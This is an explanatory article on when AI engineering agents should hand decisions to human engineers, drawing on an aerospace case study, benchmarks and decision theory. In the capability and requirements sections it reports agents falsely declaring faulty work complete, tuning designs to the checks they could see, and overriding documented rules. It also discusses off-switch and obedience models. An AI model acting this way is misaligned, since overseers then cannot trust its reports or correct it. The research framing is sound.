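# When an AI engineering agent should hand a decision to a human engineer

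## What an engineering agent does and what it means to defer

An engineering agent is an AI system that carries out a design or analysis task by running tools in a loop. It reads a file, runs a script or simulation, and uses the result to choose the next step. In current agents, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, makes those choices. Some agents work for hours without a person, so an organisation that uses one has to settle which decisions the agent may make alone and which it should hand to an engineer. Handing over a decision is called deferring, and a deferral rule determines when the agent does it. The agent should defer often enough for the engineer to catch errors, but not so often that the engineer is left with most of the work.

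### A load-preparation task at GKN Aerospace

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, March 2026) describes an agent at work on a realistic task at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet-engine components. The task involved a turbine rear structure, a load-carrying frame at the back of the engine. The engine's manufacturer owns the loads model for the whole engine and sends GKN the forces on the part. GKN's engineers convert these into load files for a finite element model, a mesh of small elements on which software computes stress and deformation.

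In the test case, a change to a neighbouring component produced a new set of forces. The geometry, mesh and method of analysis stayed the same, but the new task differed from the previous analysis in four ways. The researchers chose these differences because such changes regularly take up GKN engineers' time.

| What changed | Effect on a fixed script |
|---|---|
| File format: YAML instead of JSON | Someone must write a new parser |
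| Units: imperial instead of SI | Silent error |
| Node names: right/left instead of port/starboard | The finite element run fails later |
| Method: a factor of 1.04 on all forces in one direction | Silent error |

Mistakes in the units or the correction factor are the dangerous ones, because the script still runs to the end and produces files that look normal but contain wrong numbers. If a program reads a force in pounds as newtons, the result is too small by a factor of about 4.4. Leaving out the correction makes the affected forces about 4% too low, which few people would spot by eye.

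The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, found all four differences before it wrote any code by reading the task description, GKN's written procedure for this kind of analysis, the previous run and the new input files. The correction factor appeared only in the task description. The agent then set out a seven-step plan that dealt with each difference. After the engineer approved the plan, the agent wrote a script, ran GKN's loads-processing software and produced six load files, a summary table and a comparison with the earlier analysis.

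This engineer, who was already familiar with such agents, delegated the whole task and checked the files at the end. A second engineer, who was new to the agents, asked for one step at a time and inspected each result before requesting the next. Both engineers got the same output.

The researchers also repeated the load-preparation task ten times without changing anything between runs. A run passed only if its numbers matched the first engineer's output, which a company expert had checked, and if Claude Opus 4.6, which also powered the agent, judged that the script handled all four differences. All ten runs passed. For the journal version, published in July, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues had the agent go on to build and solve the finite element model without an engineer present. The expert reviewed the logs by hand, and the result was again ten out of ten.

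The July version adds a test relevant to deferral. The researchers changed the instructions to require the agent to stop and tell the engineer, instead of adapting, if the inputs did not match the written procedure. In all ten runs, the agent found the four differences, stopped before running the loads software and returned a summary of what it had found. Under the earlier instructions, it had worked around the same discrepancies. Noticing a problem is a separate ability from deciding who should deal with it, and here the researchers had made that decision in the instructions.

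The case involved only two engineers and one task, so it is little more than an illustration. Nobody did the same work without the agent, so the time saved and errors avoided are unknown. The agent completed ten runs without error, but the researchers' own statistical method, borrowed from aerospace materials testing, requires 29 for 90% reliability. Those ten runs also used a final configuration that took some work to reach. During development, smaller models made errors, two company documents gave contradictory settings for the computing cluster, and the team had to write down steps that experienced engineers knew from memory.

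Another limit that matters for deferral is that the agent could find everything it needed in the files. If the engine's manufacturer had mentioned the factor of 1.04 only in a phone call, the agent could not have found it by reading the files, however carefully.

### Terms

The GKN agent wrote scripts and chose the order of the work, but it left the engineering calculations to verified tools. A verified tool is software that the organisation has already checked and that always returns the same output for the same input. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues keep the LLM out of the calculations because it can return different answers to the same input.

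A requirement is a condition that the design must meet, such as a maximum stress. An objective is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, such as mass or cost. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering applications, uses this distinction to score optimisation tasks. A design earns points for an objective such as low mass only if it meets every requirement, and otherwise it scores zero. Of 231 runs on these tasks, 169 scored zero.

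An escalation happens when the agent pauses or stops and passes a question or a decision to a person. If the agent asks for information and can carry on once it has the answer, the escalation is a clarifying question. The request has to reach someone. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, does not count private reasoning about a doubt or simply stopping as asking. It counts requests for approval or permission as well as clarifying questions.

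Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give four typical occasions when an agent returns control to a person: it can answer without using tools, it has finished, it lacks critical information, or it has made reasonable efforts to get around an obstacle, such as a missing access right, and is still blocked. Only the last two call for an escalation.

An approval gate is a fixed point where work waits for a person's consent, however confident the agent is. The seven-step plan at GKN worked much like one, because the engineer had asked for a plan and the work continued after the engineer approved it. The agent did not escalate in that case; it escalated only in the runs where it halted.

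An engineer interrupts an agent by stopping it mid-task, and reviews its work by checking what it has produced, as the second GKN engineer did after every step. Both depend on the engineer noticing that something is wrong, whereas escalation depends on the agent noticing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops on its own with why people interrupt it. It samples 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions, and Claude classified the reasons. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions probably supplied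 information that the agent should have asked for.

### Three reasons to defer

An engineering agent may need to defer because it lacks information, because the goals conflict, or because the decision is not its to make.

- Lack of information: a design brief may not mention a washer, an example from Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, and then no automatic check can establish whether the material there must stay solid.
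- Conflicting goals: in an optical device that Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PhysDesignBench*, use as a test task, separating the light channels more cleanly may take more electrical power.
- Lack of authority: the GKN agent can prepare the loads and solve the finite element model, but an engineer has to sign off the results before they support the engine's certification.

The reasons differ in what the engineer has to supply. When a fact is missing, the engineer supplies it, though sometimes the agent can find it with more reading or another simulation. When goals conflict, further simulation can show how much power each gain in separation requires, but someone still has to decide which matters more. When the agent lacks authority, it needs consent even if it knows everything relevant and has the right answer. A single threshold on the agent's confidence would therefore be a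 poor deferral rule, because it might catch some missing facts but would miss the decisions that need consent.

An agent can have more than one reason to defer at once. A missing password, for instance, blocks the work and may also be a sign that nobody meant the agent to open that system.

### How capable agents are at design

How often an agent needs help depends partly on how good it is at the work, and that has changed quickly. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) set 101 design tasks from nine fields of engineering, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, passed about 34% of them. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, December 2026) tested eleven agents on 200 mechanical-engineering tasks, ranging from rebuilding a part to optimising a structure under load, and the strongest scored 75.0%. The tasks differ, so the two figures do not measure a rate of progress, but current agents can clearly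 do a good deal of real mechanical design. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that reshaped a magnesium stent by adjusting about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model. Using at most fifteen simulations, it cut the strain measure it was minimising by a third, for $19 in AI model fees.

Agents still do badly on harder or more open-ended tasks. Momeni and colleagues gave agents 26 tasks, most of them in photonics, the engineering of devices that guide light. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met their performance targets. In EngiWorld, the best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of the runs that involved passing work between several applications succeeded.

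How agents fail matters most for deferral, because an agent that treats its work as finished has no reason to ask anything. The two strongest models in EngiWorld failed mainly by declaring faulty work complete. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87% of its failed runs and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. Wu found that design agents tuned their parts to the checks they could run during the task, then failed the final judge, which applies load checks the agents had not seen.

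Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) measured this in *Done Is Not Correct*, using somewhat older and smaller models to write code for simple machine parts. When the models answered in one go, 14.1% of attempts ended with a claim of completion and a valid-looking part that had at least one wrong feature. The share fell to 3.2% when the agent had to look at measurements of the finished part before it could claim completion. But measurement helps only when the specification is right. In the stent project, a person still writes the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept a wrong one and report success.

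### Why the evidence on asking comes from software

Far fewer studies measure whether agents ask when they should, and most of those use coding agents, partly because people use agents most for coding. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls on its public interface, while no other field made up more than a few percent.

Coding tasks are also convenient for research because a researcher can take an existing task that comes with automatic tests, remove a fact from its description and see whether the agent asks for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks in much this way, half from software repair and half from database queries. Physical design offers fewer ready-made tasks. Momeni and colleagues point out that nobody can determine a device's performance from its code alone, so their experts had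 to build a simulation-based evaluator and a reference solution for every task.

A few studies look at agents that ask questions in physical design. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) trains an agent to ask the user about unclear dimensions before it generates a part, because even small dimensional errors can cause manufacturing failures. Yang and Wang tested agents on 50 written briefs for topology optimisation, a method in which software decides where in a block to place material. Giving their main agent geometry tools raised its correct responses from 37 to 44, but the agent also delivered more wrong specifications as finished work, and these passed every automatic rule. The solver can also converge even when the agent has misread the problem.

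When Yang and Wang let the agent ask questions, the remaining errors disappeared, but it also asked about briefs that were already complete. A program with the reference facts on file answered its questions, so, as Yang and Wang say, the perfect score does not establish how the agent would do with engineers, who may be busy, unsure or mistaken.

Even within software, the rates vary widely. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the planted gaps in the database tasks by asking, but only 35% in the software-repair tasks. The GKN agent used the same model and caught all four differences in each of ten runs. It probably did better because it only had to compare documents that contained the answers, while in HiL-Bench the model could get the answers only by asking.

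A programmer can also often undo a bad change in minutes, while a wrong dimension that reaches the workshop wastes material and weeks of time. It is reasonable to expect the kinds of error that researchers find in coding agents, such as guessing at a missing value and carrying on, to appear in physical design too, since the same models do both jobs. Given the differences between the two fields, the percentages are much less likely to carry over, as is any rule about how many questions are worth asking.

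## The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Suppose an agent is designing a bracket and the brief omits the load case, the set of forces the bracket must withstand. The agent could infer a load case from similar parts and carry on, or it could ask the engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be, and how much delay and interruption the question would cause.

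### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. L covers everything that follows from the mistake, such as rework and scrapped material, and c covers the engineer's time and any delay. If the agent guesses, it loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss, the average over many such cases, is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and the engineer always knows the answer, it loses only c. The agent should therefore ask when

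(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of the load case, a mistake would take 40 engineer-hours to fix, and asking takes half an hour. Fixing wrong guesses would then take 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours on average, sixteen times as long as asking.

By the same rule, the agent should ask whenever p is below a threshold of 1 − c/L, which here is 98.75%. Even an agent that is 95% sure should ask, because guessing would still lose two hours on average. If the mistake took only two hours to fix, the threshold would drop to 75%, and the agent that is 80% sure should guess. So besides missing decisions that need consent, a single confidence threshold would make the agent ask too often when a mistake would be quick to fix and too rarely when it would be slow to fix.

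### What an answer is worth

The 8 hours in the bracket example are the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the answer before it acts. *The Value of Information in War*, an introduction to the idea, traces it to Ronald Howard of Stanford University in 1966. In its example, a person without an umbrella faces a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss is $50, which is again (1 − p)L.

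A perfect forecast may be worth much less than $50, because the person could buy an umbrella. If umbrellas cost $10, always buying one costs $10 and buying one only when the forecast is for rain costs $1 on average, so the forecast is worth the difference, $9.

Engineering agents often have a similar safe option, such as designing the bracket for the heavier of two possible loads. If the extra mass and machining are equivalent to losing 3 hours on average, the agent's smallest average loss without asking is 3 hours instead of 8, so the answer is worth at most 3 hours. That still justifies a half-hour question, but by a smaller margin.

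Low confidence is a reason to ask only when some possible answer would change the design. For example, the agent may think that loads of 2 and 3 kilonewtons are equally likely, but if the thinnest plate the workshop can machine would carry either, the bracket will be the same. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of summer-school notes, presents a basic theorem of decision theory with the same condition, which says that waiting for evidence is strictly better if the evidence is free and might change the decision.

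*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats an LLM agent's choice to ask in the same way, weighing the value of asking against the interruption and delay it causes. That value falls as the agent builds more work on its guess. The paper cites a 2018 method by Rao and Daumé that ranks possible clarifying questions by expected value. An agent with several doubts could use such a ranking to choose the most useful question.

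### The option not to answer

Researchers in pattern recognition reached the same inequality from a different problem. A program that reads handwritten digits can either name a digit or reject the image and leave it to a person. Chow derived the best rule for rejecting in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the program should reject when the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. For the bracket, c is half an hour divided by the 40 hours at stake, or 0.0125, so the threshold is again 98.75%.

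Using the rule requires putting the costs of errors and rejections on one scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this is difficult when the two costs have different physical units. An engineering firm, for example, may well struggle to compare the cost of a cracked bracket with the cost of interrupting an engineer.

Franc and his co-authors analyse two ways around the problem. One is to cap the average loss on the cases that the program decides alone, and let it decide as many as it can within the cap. The other is to fix the share of cases that it must decide, and minimise the average loss on those. They prove that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to work out the expected loss for each case and reject those above a threshold, and that only the threshold differs. A firm that cannot quantify the harm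 of an interruption could therefore allow, say, five questions per project, and the agent should use them on the decisions with the largest expected loss.

### An engineer who can be wrong

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, regardless of what the person then does with the case. But if the engineer gives the wrong load case 10% of the time and the agent follows the answer, the expected cost of asking is c + 0.1L, or 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 hours.

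| Agent's chance of being right | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 4.5 hours | Ask |
| 90% | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | Guess |

The better choice switches at 88.75%, well below the 98.75% for an engineer who is always right.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the general problem learning to defer. They train a model either to predict or to pass the case to a person, whose errors count as part of the system's errors. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty.

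*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert has no cost, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. The paper also allows for a cost of consulting the expert, which gives the calculation in the table.

The agent should use the engineer's error rate on the case in hand, because the 10% figure is an average over many kinds of question. Suppose 40 hours are at stake. An engineer who knows the customer may be right about load cases 99% of the time, so asking would lose 0.9 hours on average. The agent should then ask even if it is 95% sure, because guessing would lose 2 hours. The same engineer may be right only 85% of the time about how fine a mesh the stress calculation needs. Asking would then lose 6.5 hours,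 while an agent that is also right 85% of the time would lose only 6 by deciding alone. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) is part of work that extends the method to several experts, so that the model also learns whom to ask.

These methods learn from records of experts' past decisions, which are scarce. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting real records and used partly synthetic data, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in several of their tests. Few engineering firms are likely to have thousands of past answers sorted by type of question, so their estimates of an engineer's error rate will be rough.

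The agent can also question the engineer's answer. Suppose there are two possible load cases, the agent and the engineer are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 18% of the time. If two hours of checking settles each disagreement, the only mistakes left are the 1% of cases in which both are wrong. The average time lost is 0.5 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.26 hours, compared with 4 hours for guessing and 4.5 for asking and following the answer unchecked. At 90% confidence, asking is therefore worthwhile again if the agent treats the answer as evidence. The benefit is smaller if both have misread the same ambiguous drawing, because they then make the same mistake.

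### When the agent does not know what people want

The bracket has a correct load case, even if the agent does not know it. But an agent can also have all the facts and still be unsure which result the engineer would prefer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of uncertainty with a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

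Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges reliably, the person allows the action only when U is positive. The result is U when the action is allowed and 0 when it is blocked, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

Suppose an engineering agent is considering replacing a bolted bracket with a one-piece version that is lighter but harder to repair. It estimates a 70% chance that the customer cares mainly about mass, in which case the change is worth 10 engineer-hours. It estimates a 30% chance that the customer cares mainly about repair, in which case the change does harm equivalent to 20 engineer-hours.

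- Making the change at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 hour.
- Dropping the idea is worth 0.
- Proposing it and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 hours.

Waiting gains 6 hours over acting at once, because the engineer prevents that much harm on average. Subtracting half an hour for the question leaves 5.5 hours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the gain from waiting closely parallels the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. If the robot were already certain that U was positive, it would gain nothing by waiting.

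Waiting is worth less if the engineer is unreliable. If the engineer makes the wrong call 10% of the time, whichever answer is right, waiting for the bracket decision is worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 6 = 5.7 hours, which is still much more than acting at once. But if the agent were 98% sure that the customer cared mainly about mass, acting would be worth 9.4 hours and waiting about 8.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to let a fallible person stop it, while one that is too uncertain waits too often to be of much use.

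Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) take this objection to deferring further in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants. A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person's own judgement. They prove that the best robot that infers what the person wants does at least as well on average, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

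They reply that the proof holds only if the robot has the right model of what people care about. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what mattered could do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, and that robot still did better than the obedient one. An engineering agent would have a similar problem if it considered mass and stress but not access for maintenance. An instruction to keep a heavy removable panel would look like a mistake to the agent, and it would be wrong to overrule it.

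Milli and her co-authors conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. Their argument is persuasive for engineering agents, which rarely have a complete list of what a customer cares about. Unlike the robot in the paper, an engineering agent can also ask about an instruction that looks wrong before following it.

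### Whether the agent's confidence is right

All these calculations need a value for p, and often the agent itself is the only source. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated agent is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence in its load case but is right only 80% of the time when it states that level of confidence. It will estimate the expected loss at 0.4 hours, skip the half-hour question and lose 8 hours on average.

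Most research on measuring the confidence of LLMs still deals with single questions and answers, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026). Agents work through many steps, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be calibrated on every step and still give a misleading picture of the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per run and is right on each one 90% of the time, matching its stated confidence. The share of runs without errors is 90% if the errors all fall in the same runs, about 35% if they are independent, and zero if every run has exactly one.

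Lin and his co-authors also tested four models on real runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in the runs, and averaging over all stages hid it. In a design task, the late stages are when the most work depends on earlier choices.

Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model, for example from unreliable tools, and Lin and colleagues note that the model cannot estimate this part by introspection. They argue that whether changing course now would alter the outcome matters more than how likely the run is to fail. This is close to estimating the value of information at each step.

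On this evidence, firms should not use an agent's stated confidence directly in the inequality. When mistakes are expensive, a rough estimate is often enough. The bracket agent, for example, should ask whenever its confidence is below 98.75%. But an agent that reports near-certainty without good reason may guess when it should ask.

### Asking with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can control the error rate even when the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot that plans with an LLM should ask a person. In its basic form, KnowNo works as follows:

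1. The researchers collect example scenarios, 400 in their tests, and label the correct next action in each.
2. For each scenario, the LLM proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers set a cut-off that the correct option clears in the desired share of the examples, such as 85%.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that clears the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

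With a cut-off of 0.3, an agent that scored three load cases at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 would keep the first two and ask the engineer which applies.

To set the cut-off, Ren and colleagues calculate 1 minus the correct option's score in each example and sort the results from smallest to largest. With N examples and a permitted error rate ε, they take the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and a 15% error rate, that is the 341st value. The cut-off is 1 minus this value. They then make the setting slightly stricter to be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the examples they collected.

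The method guarantees that the correct option will be among those kept in at least the chosen share of new scenarios. This holds even if the LLM's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. On kitchen tasks with an 85% target, the system still met the target with the older GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, the target was 75%. The robot chose a correct plan in 76% of trials and completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked at least once in 92% of trials, so the result depended heavily on the person.

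To turn this guarantee into a rate of completed tasks, Ren and colleagues assume that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the LLM describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its weakest step.

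Most of these assumptions are less likely to hold in open-ended design. A designer rarely chooses from five options, and if the right structure is not on the list, the engineer has to supply it. A new product may differ from the examples in ways that matter. Labelling 400 multi-step robot scenarios took about four hours, but answering a single design question correctly can take a long series of simulations or a physical test.

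The guarantee is also an average that counts every failure equally. An agent could meet a 95% target and still fail on the rare load cases that do the most damage. Conformal prediction probably suits narrow choices that a firm makes repeatedly, such as choosing among a few standard ways of fixing a familiar part in a simulation.

### Replacing questions with a track record

A firm can also estimate p by checking how often the agent has been right on the same kind of decision. If the agent's true pass rate is r and the runs are independent, the probability of k passes in a row is rᵏ. An agent with a 90% pass rate has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten straight passes are weak evidence that its pass rate is above 90%.

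An agent with a pass rate of 90% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, so after 29 clean runs the firm can have 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. For the same confidence that the rate is above r, the firm needs k clean runs, where k is the smallest whole number for which rᵏ is no more than 0.05. This is ln(0.05)/ln(r), rounded up.

| Runs with no failures | Pass rate supported with 95% confidence |
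|---|---|
| 10 | about 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The ten clean runs at GKN therefore support a pass rate of only about 74%. An agent that failed one run in four would pass ten runs in a row about 6% of the time. With one failure, the firm needs 46 runs instead of 29 to support a 90% pass rate.

Under the deferral rule, the bracket agent could stop asking the engineer who is always right once its pass rate reached 98.75%, and supporting that rate takes 239 clean runs. If a mistake wasted 5 hours instead of 40, the threshold would be 90% and 29 runs would be enough. When L is much larger than c, the number of runs needed is roughly 3L/c.

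Someone has to check each of those runs. If a check takes half an hour, the same as a question, 239 checks take about 120 hours, which is worthwhile only for decisions the firm expects to repeat hundreds of times. The 95% standard is also cautious, and a firm could act on its best estimate instead. If it starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, its estimate after k clean runs is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which reaches 98.75% after 78 runs.

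The agent's record applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. A new model version, a reworded prompt, an updated simulation tool or a revised company procedure can change the pass rate, so the count should restart after any of these changes. One of the requirements Pradas-Gómez and colleagues set for engineering automation is that the firm fix and log the model, prompt, tool versions and inputs. Without that log, the firm may not know that conditions have changed.

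A new kind of task also needs its own count. Ten repeats of one load-preparation task show how consistently the agent does that task, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on ten different tasks. The formula doesn't count earlier runs after even a small change, such as a corrected typo in the prompt, so engineers have to judge how much of the old record still applies. If the firm keeps past tasks with known answers, it can rerun them after each change and compare the results automatically, so engineers don't have to check every run.

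## Missing and ambiguous requirements

The rule for asking works only if the agent knows something is missing. It first has to find the gaps in a brief, then work out which ones need an engineer's answer. Suppose the brief for a bracket reads: "Hold the 12 kg pump at the end of a 200 mm arm. Bolt to the frame with the usual hole pattern. Must survive transport." This brief has three kinds of gap.

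- Absent value: the design depends on a quantity, and no source open to the agent contains it. To check that the bracket survives transport, the agent needs a shock acceleration, and neither the brief nor the project files give one.
- Ambiguous phrase: the wording has two or more technically sound readings that lead to different designs, and no source settles which one the writer meant. The 200 mm arm could end at the pump's mounting face or at its centre of mass. If the centre of mass lies 60 mm beyond the mounting face, the bending moment at the frame is 30% larger on one reading than on the other.
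- Apparent gap: the brief leaves something out, but a standard, a drawing or an earlier analysis supplies it. The frame drawing shows four M8 holes on an 80 mm square, so the agent can look up the usual pattern.

Only missing values and ambiguous phrases justify a question to the engineer, because the agent can't resolve them by reading further. Asking about something the agent can look up, such as a hole pattern, would interrupt the engineer unnecessarily, and the engineer might answer from memory and get it wrong.

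A one-sentence request can leave several requirements unstated. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked an LLM for a finite element model of a cube under uniaxial compression (squeezed along one axis). The request did not specify the cube's size, its material, how far to compress it or how to hold it in place. The LLM returned a script for a 10 mm steel cube, shortened by 0.5 mm, with its bottom face fixed in every direction.

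When Lei and colleagues added a step for checking the request, the agent replied with a list of seven points before building anything. The cube's size and the load were missing. "Uniaxial compression" was ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the bottom face can spread sideways. The agent said it would use millimetres and newtons unless the engineer objected, rather than asking which units to use. Lei and colleagues limit this first list to what the agent needs to choose a modelling approach, and leave details such as material parameters for later.

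### Gaps that the project files fill

Apparent gaps in requirements are common, at least in software. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project itself.

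TiGanEval is a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two, but the agent can discover all five from code, records or experiments. An LLM plays the user, who doesn't know the remaining requirements, so asking is little help. In one example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

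When the instruction listed all five requirements, eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. In 25 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent had replaced a documented rule with one of its own. In 21, the agent changed nothing after its own test run showed the violation. In 10, it acted on the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

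The gap was wider on the research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that if software breaks an unstated requirement, something usually fails when the agent runs it, whereas in research the agent has to find the requirement by reading the records. Much design work is probably more like the research tasks. For example, a stress simulation of the bracket will finish even if the bolt holes are closer to the edge than the company's design standard allows. The agent therefore has to read the relevant standards and earlier analyses before it can tell which requirements are actually missing.

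### Gaps that do not affect the design

As with the plate that could carry either load, some real gaps need no answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, turn this into a test for topology optimisation:

1. A person lists the open details and their plausible values. Each complete combination of values is a reading of the brief.
2. The program computes the best design it can find for each reading.
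3. It takes a candidate design and works out its compliance, a measure of how much it gives under load, for each reading. The loss is this compliance divided by that of the best design for the reading, minus 1.
4. If the loss is at most 5% for every reading, the program accepts the design. Otherwise it asks a question, removes the readings that the answer rules out, and tries again.

The test has to use the design that the agent would actually deliver. Yang and Wang show why with two springs that share one unit of material. A spring with a share x has stiffness x³. The forces on the two springs are θ² and (1 − θ)², and the brief does not give θ. The total compliance is

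θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³

The value of θ matters because the best design sets x = θ, even though that design's compliance is 1 for every θ. If the agent assumes that θ is 0.5 when the true value is 0.2, the compliance is 3.29, a loss of 229%.

Yang and Wang applied the method to 36 problems from research papers that left details open, treating each of the 134 readings in turn as the intended one. In 26 of the 36 problems, the design for the default reading failed on at least one other reading. Asking about every open detail required 188 questions and the method required 105, not counting a few that the program always asked, such as the direction of the load. A simpler version, which tested only the default design and asked when that design failed, required 117, so most of the saving came from checking whether a question was needed.

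A small design change can also remove the need to ask a question. In a two-dimensional cantilever, moving the load a short way from mid-height multiplied the compliance by about 2,000. With a thin strip of solid material along the loaded edge, the same move raised the compliance by only 4.2%, within the tolerance.

Avoiding each question took about three minutes of computing in two dimensions and 39 minutes in three. That is worthwhile if the engineer is busy or slow to reply. But the test covers only the listed interpretations, so it cannot catch a gap that nobody thought of.

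### Stating an assumption instead of asking

When the answer does matter, the agent can still do something between asking and guessing. It can choose a value, tell the engineer, and carry on in a way that makes the value easy to change. Let r be the time the engineer takes to read the note, q the probability that the engineer catches a wrong assumption in time, and k the cost of correcting it at that point. With p and L as before, the expected cost is

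r + (1 − p)[qk + (1 − q)L]

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its load case, 40 hours are at stake, reading the note takes three minutes, and correcting the value takes an hour.

| What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Guesses and says nothing | 8 hours |
| Asks an engineer who is available | 0.5 hours |
| Asks an engineer who is away, at a cost of 2 hours | 2 hours |
| States the assumption; engineer catches 90% of wrong ones | 1.0 hours |
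| States the assumption; engineer catches 50% of wrong ones | 4.2 hours |

Asking is best if the engineer can answer at once. If the engineer is away, stating an assumption and continuing is better, provided the engineer later catches at least 78% of the wrong assumptions. The assumption also has to be reversible. Correcting it takes an hour only while the agent can change one parameter and rerun everything that depends on it. Catching a mistake helps little after the workshop has cut the metal, so the engineer should confirm the assumption before then.

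Engineers may find it hard to catch wrong assumptions from an agent's notes alone. In one of Yang and Wang's tests on their 50 design briefs, the agent had to assume any missing facts. It delivered 47 specifications, six of them wrong. It noted an assumption in five of those six, but also in 19 of the 41 correct ones. An engineer who checked every specification with a noted assumption would have checked 24 and caught at most five of the six errors.

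Labelling the source of each value did not separate correct specifications from wrong ones either, because the labels marked every error but also most of the correct specifications. The labels did help to limit questions. When the agent could ask freely, it asked 59 questions and got a perfect score. When it could ask only about values it had labelled as assumed, it asked six and handled 47 of the 50 briefs correctly. It got the other three wrong because it failed to ask about values that it had itself labelled as assumed. Yang and Wang suggest requiring the agent to settle, before release, every assumption that changes the design, but they have not tested this.

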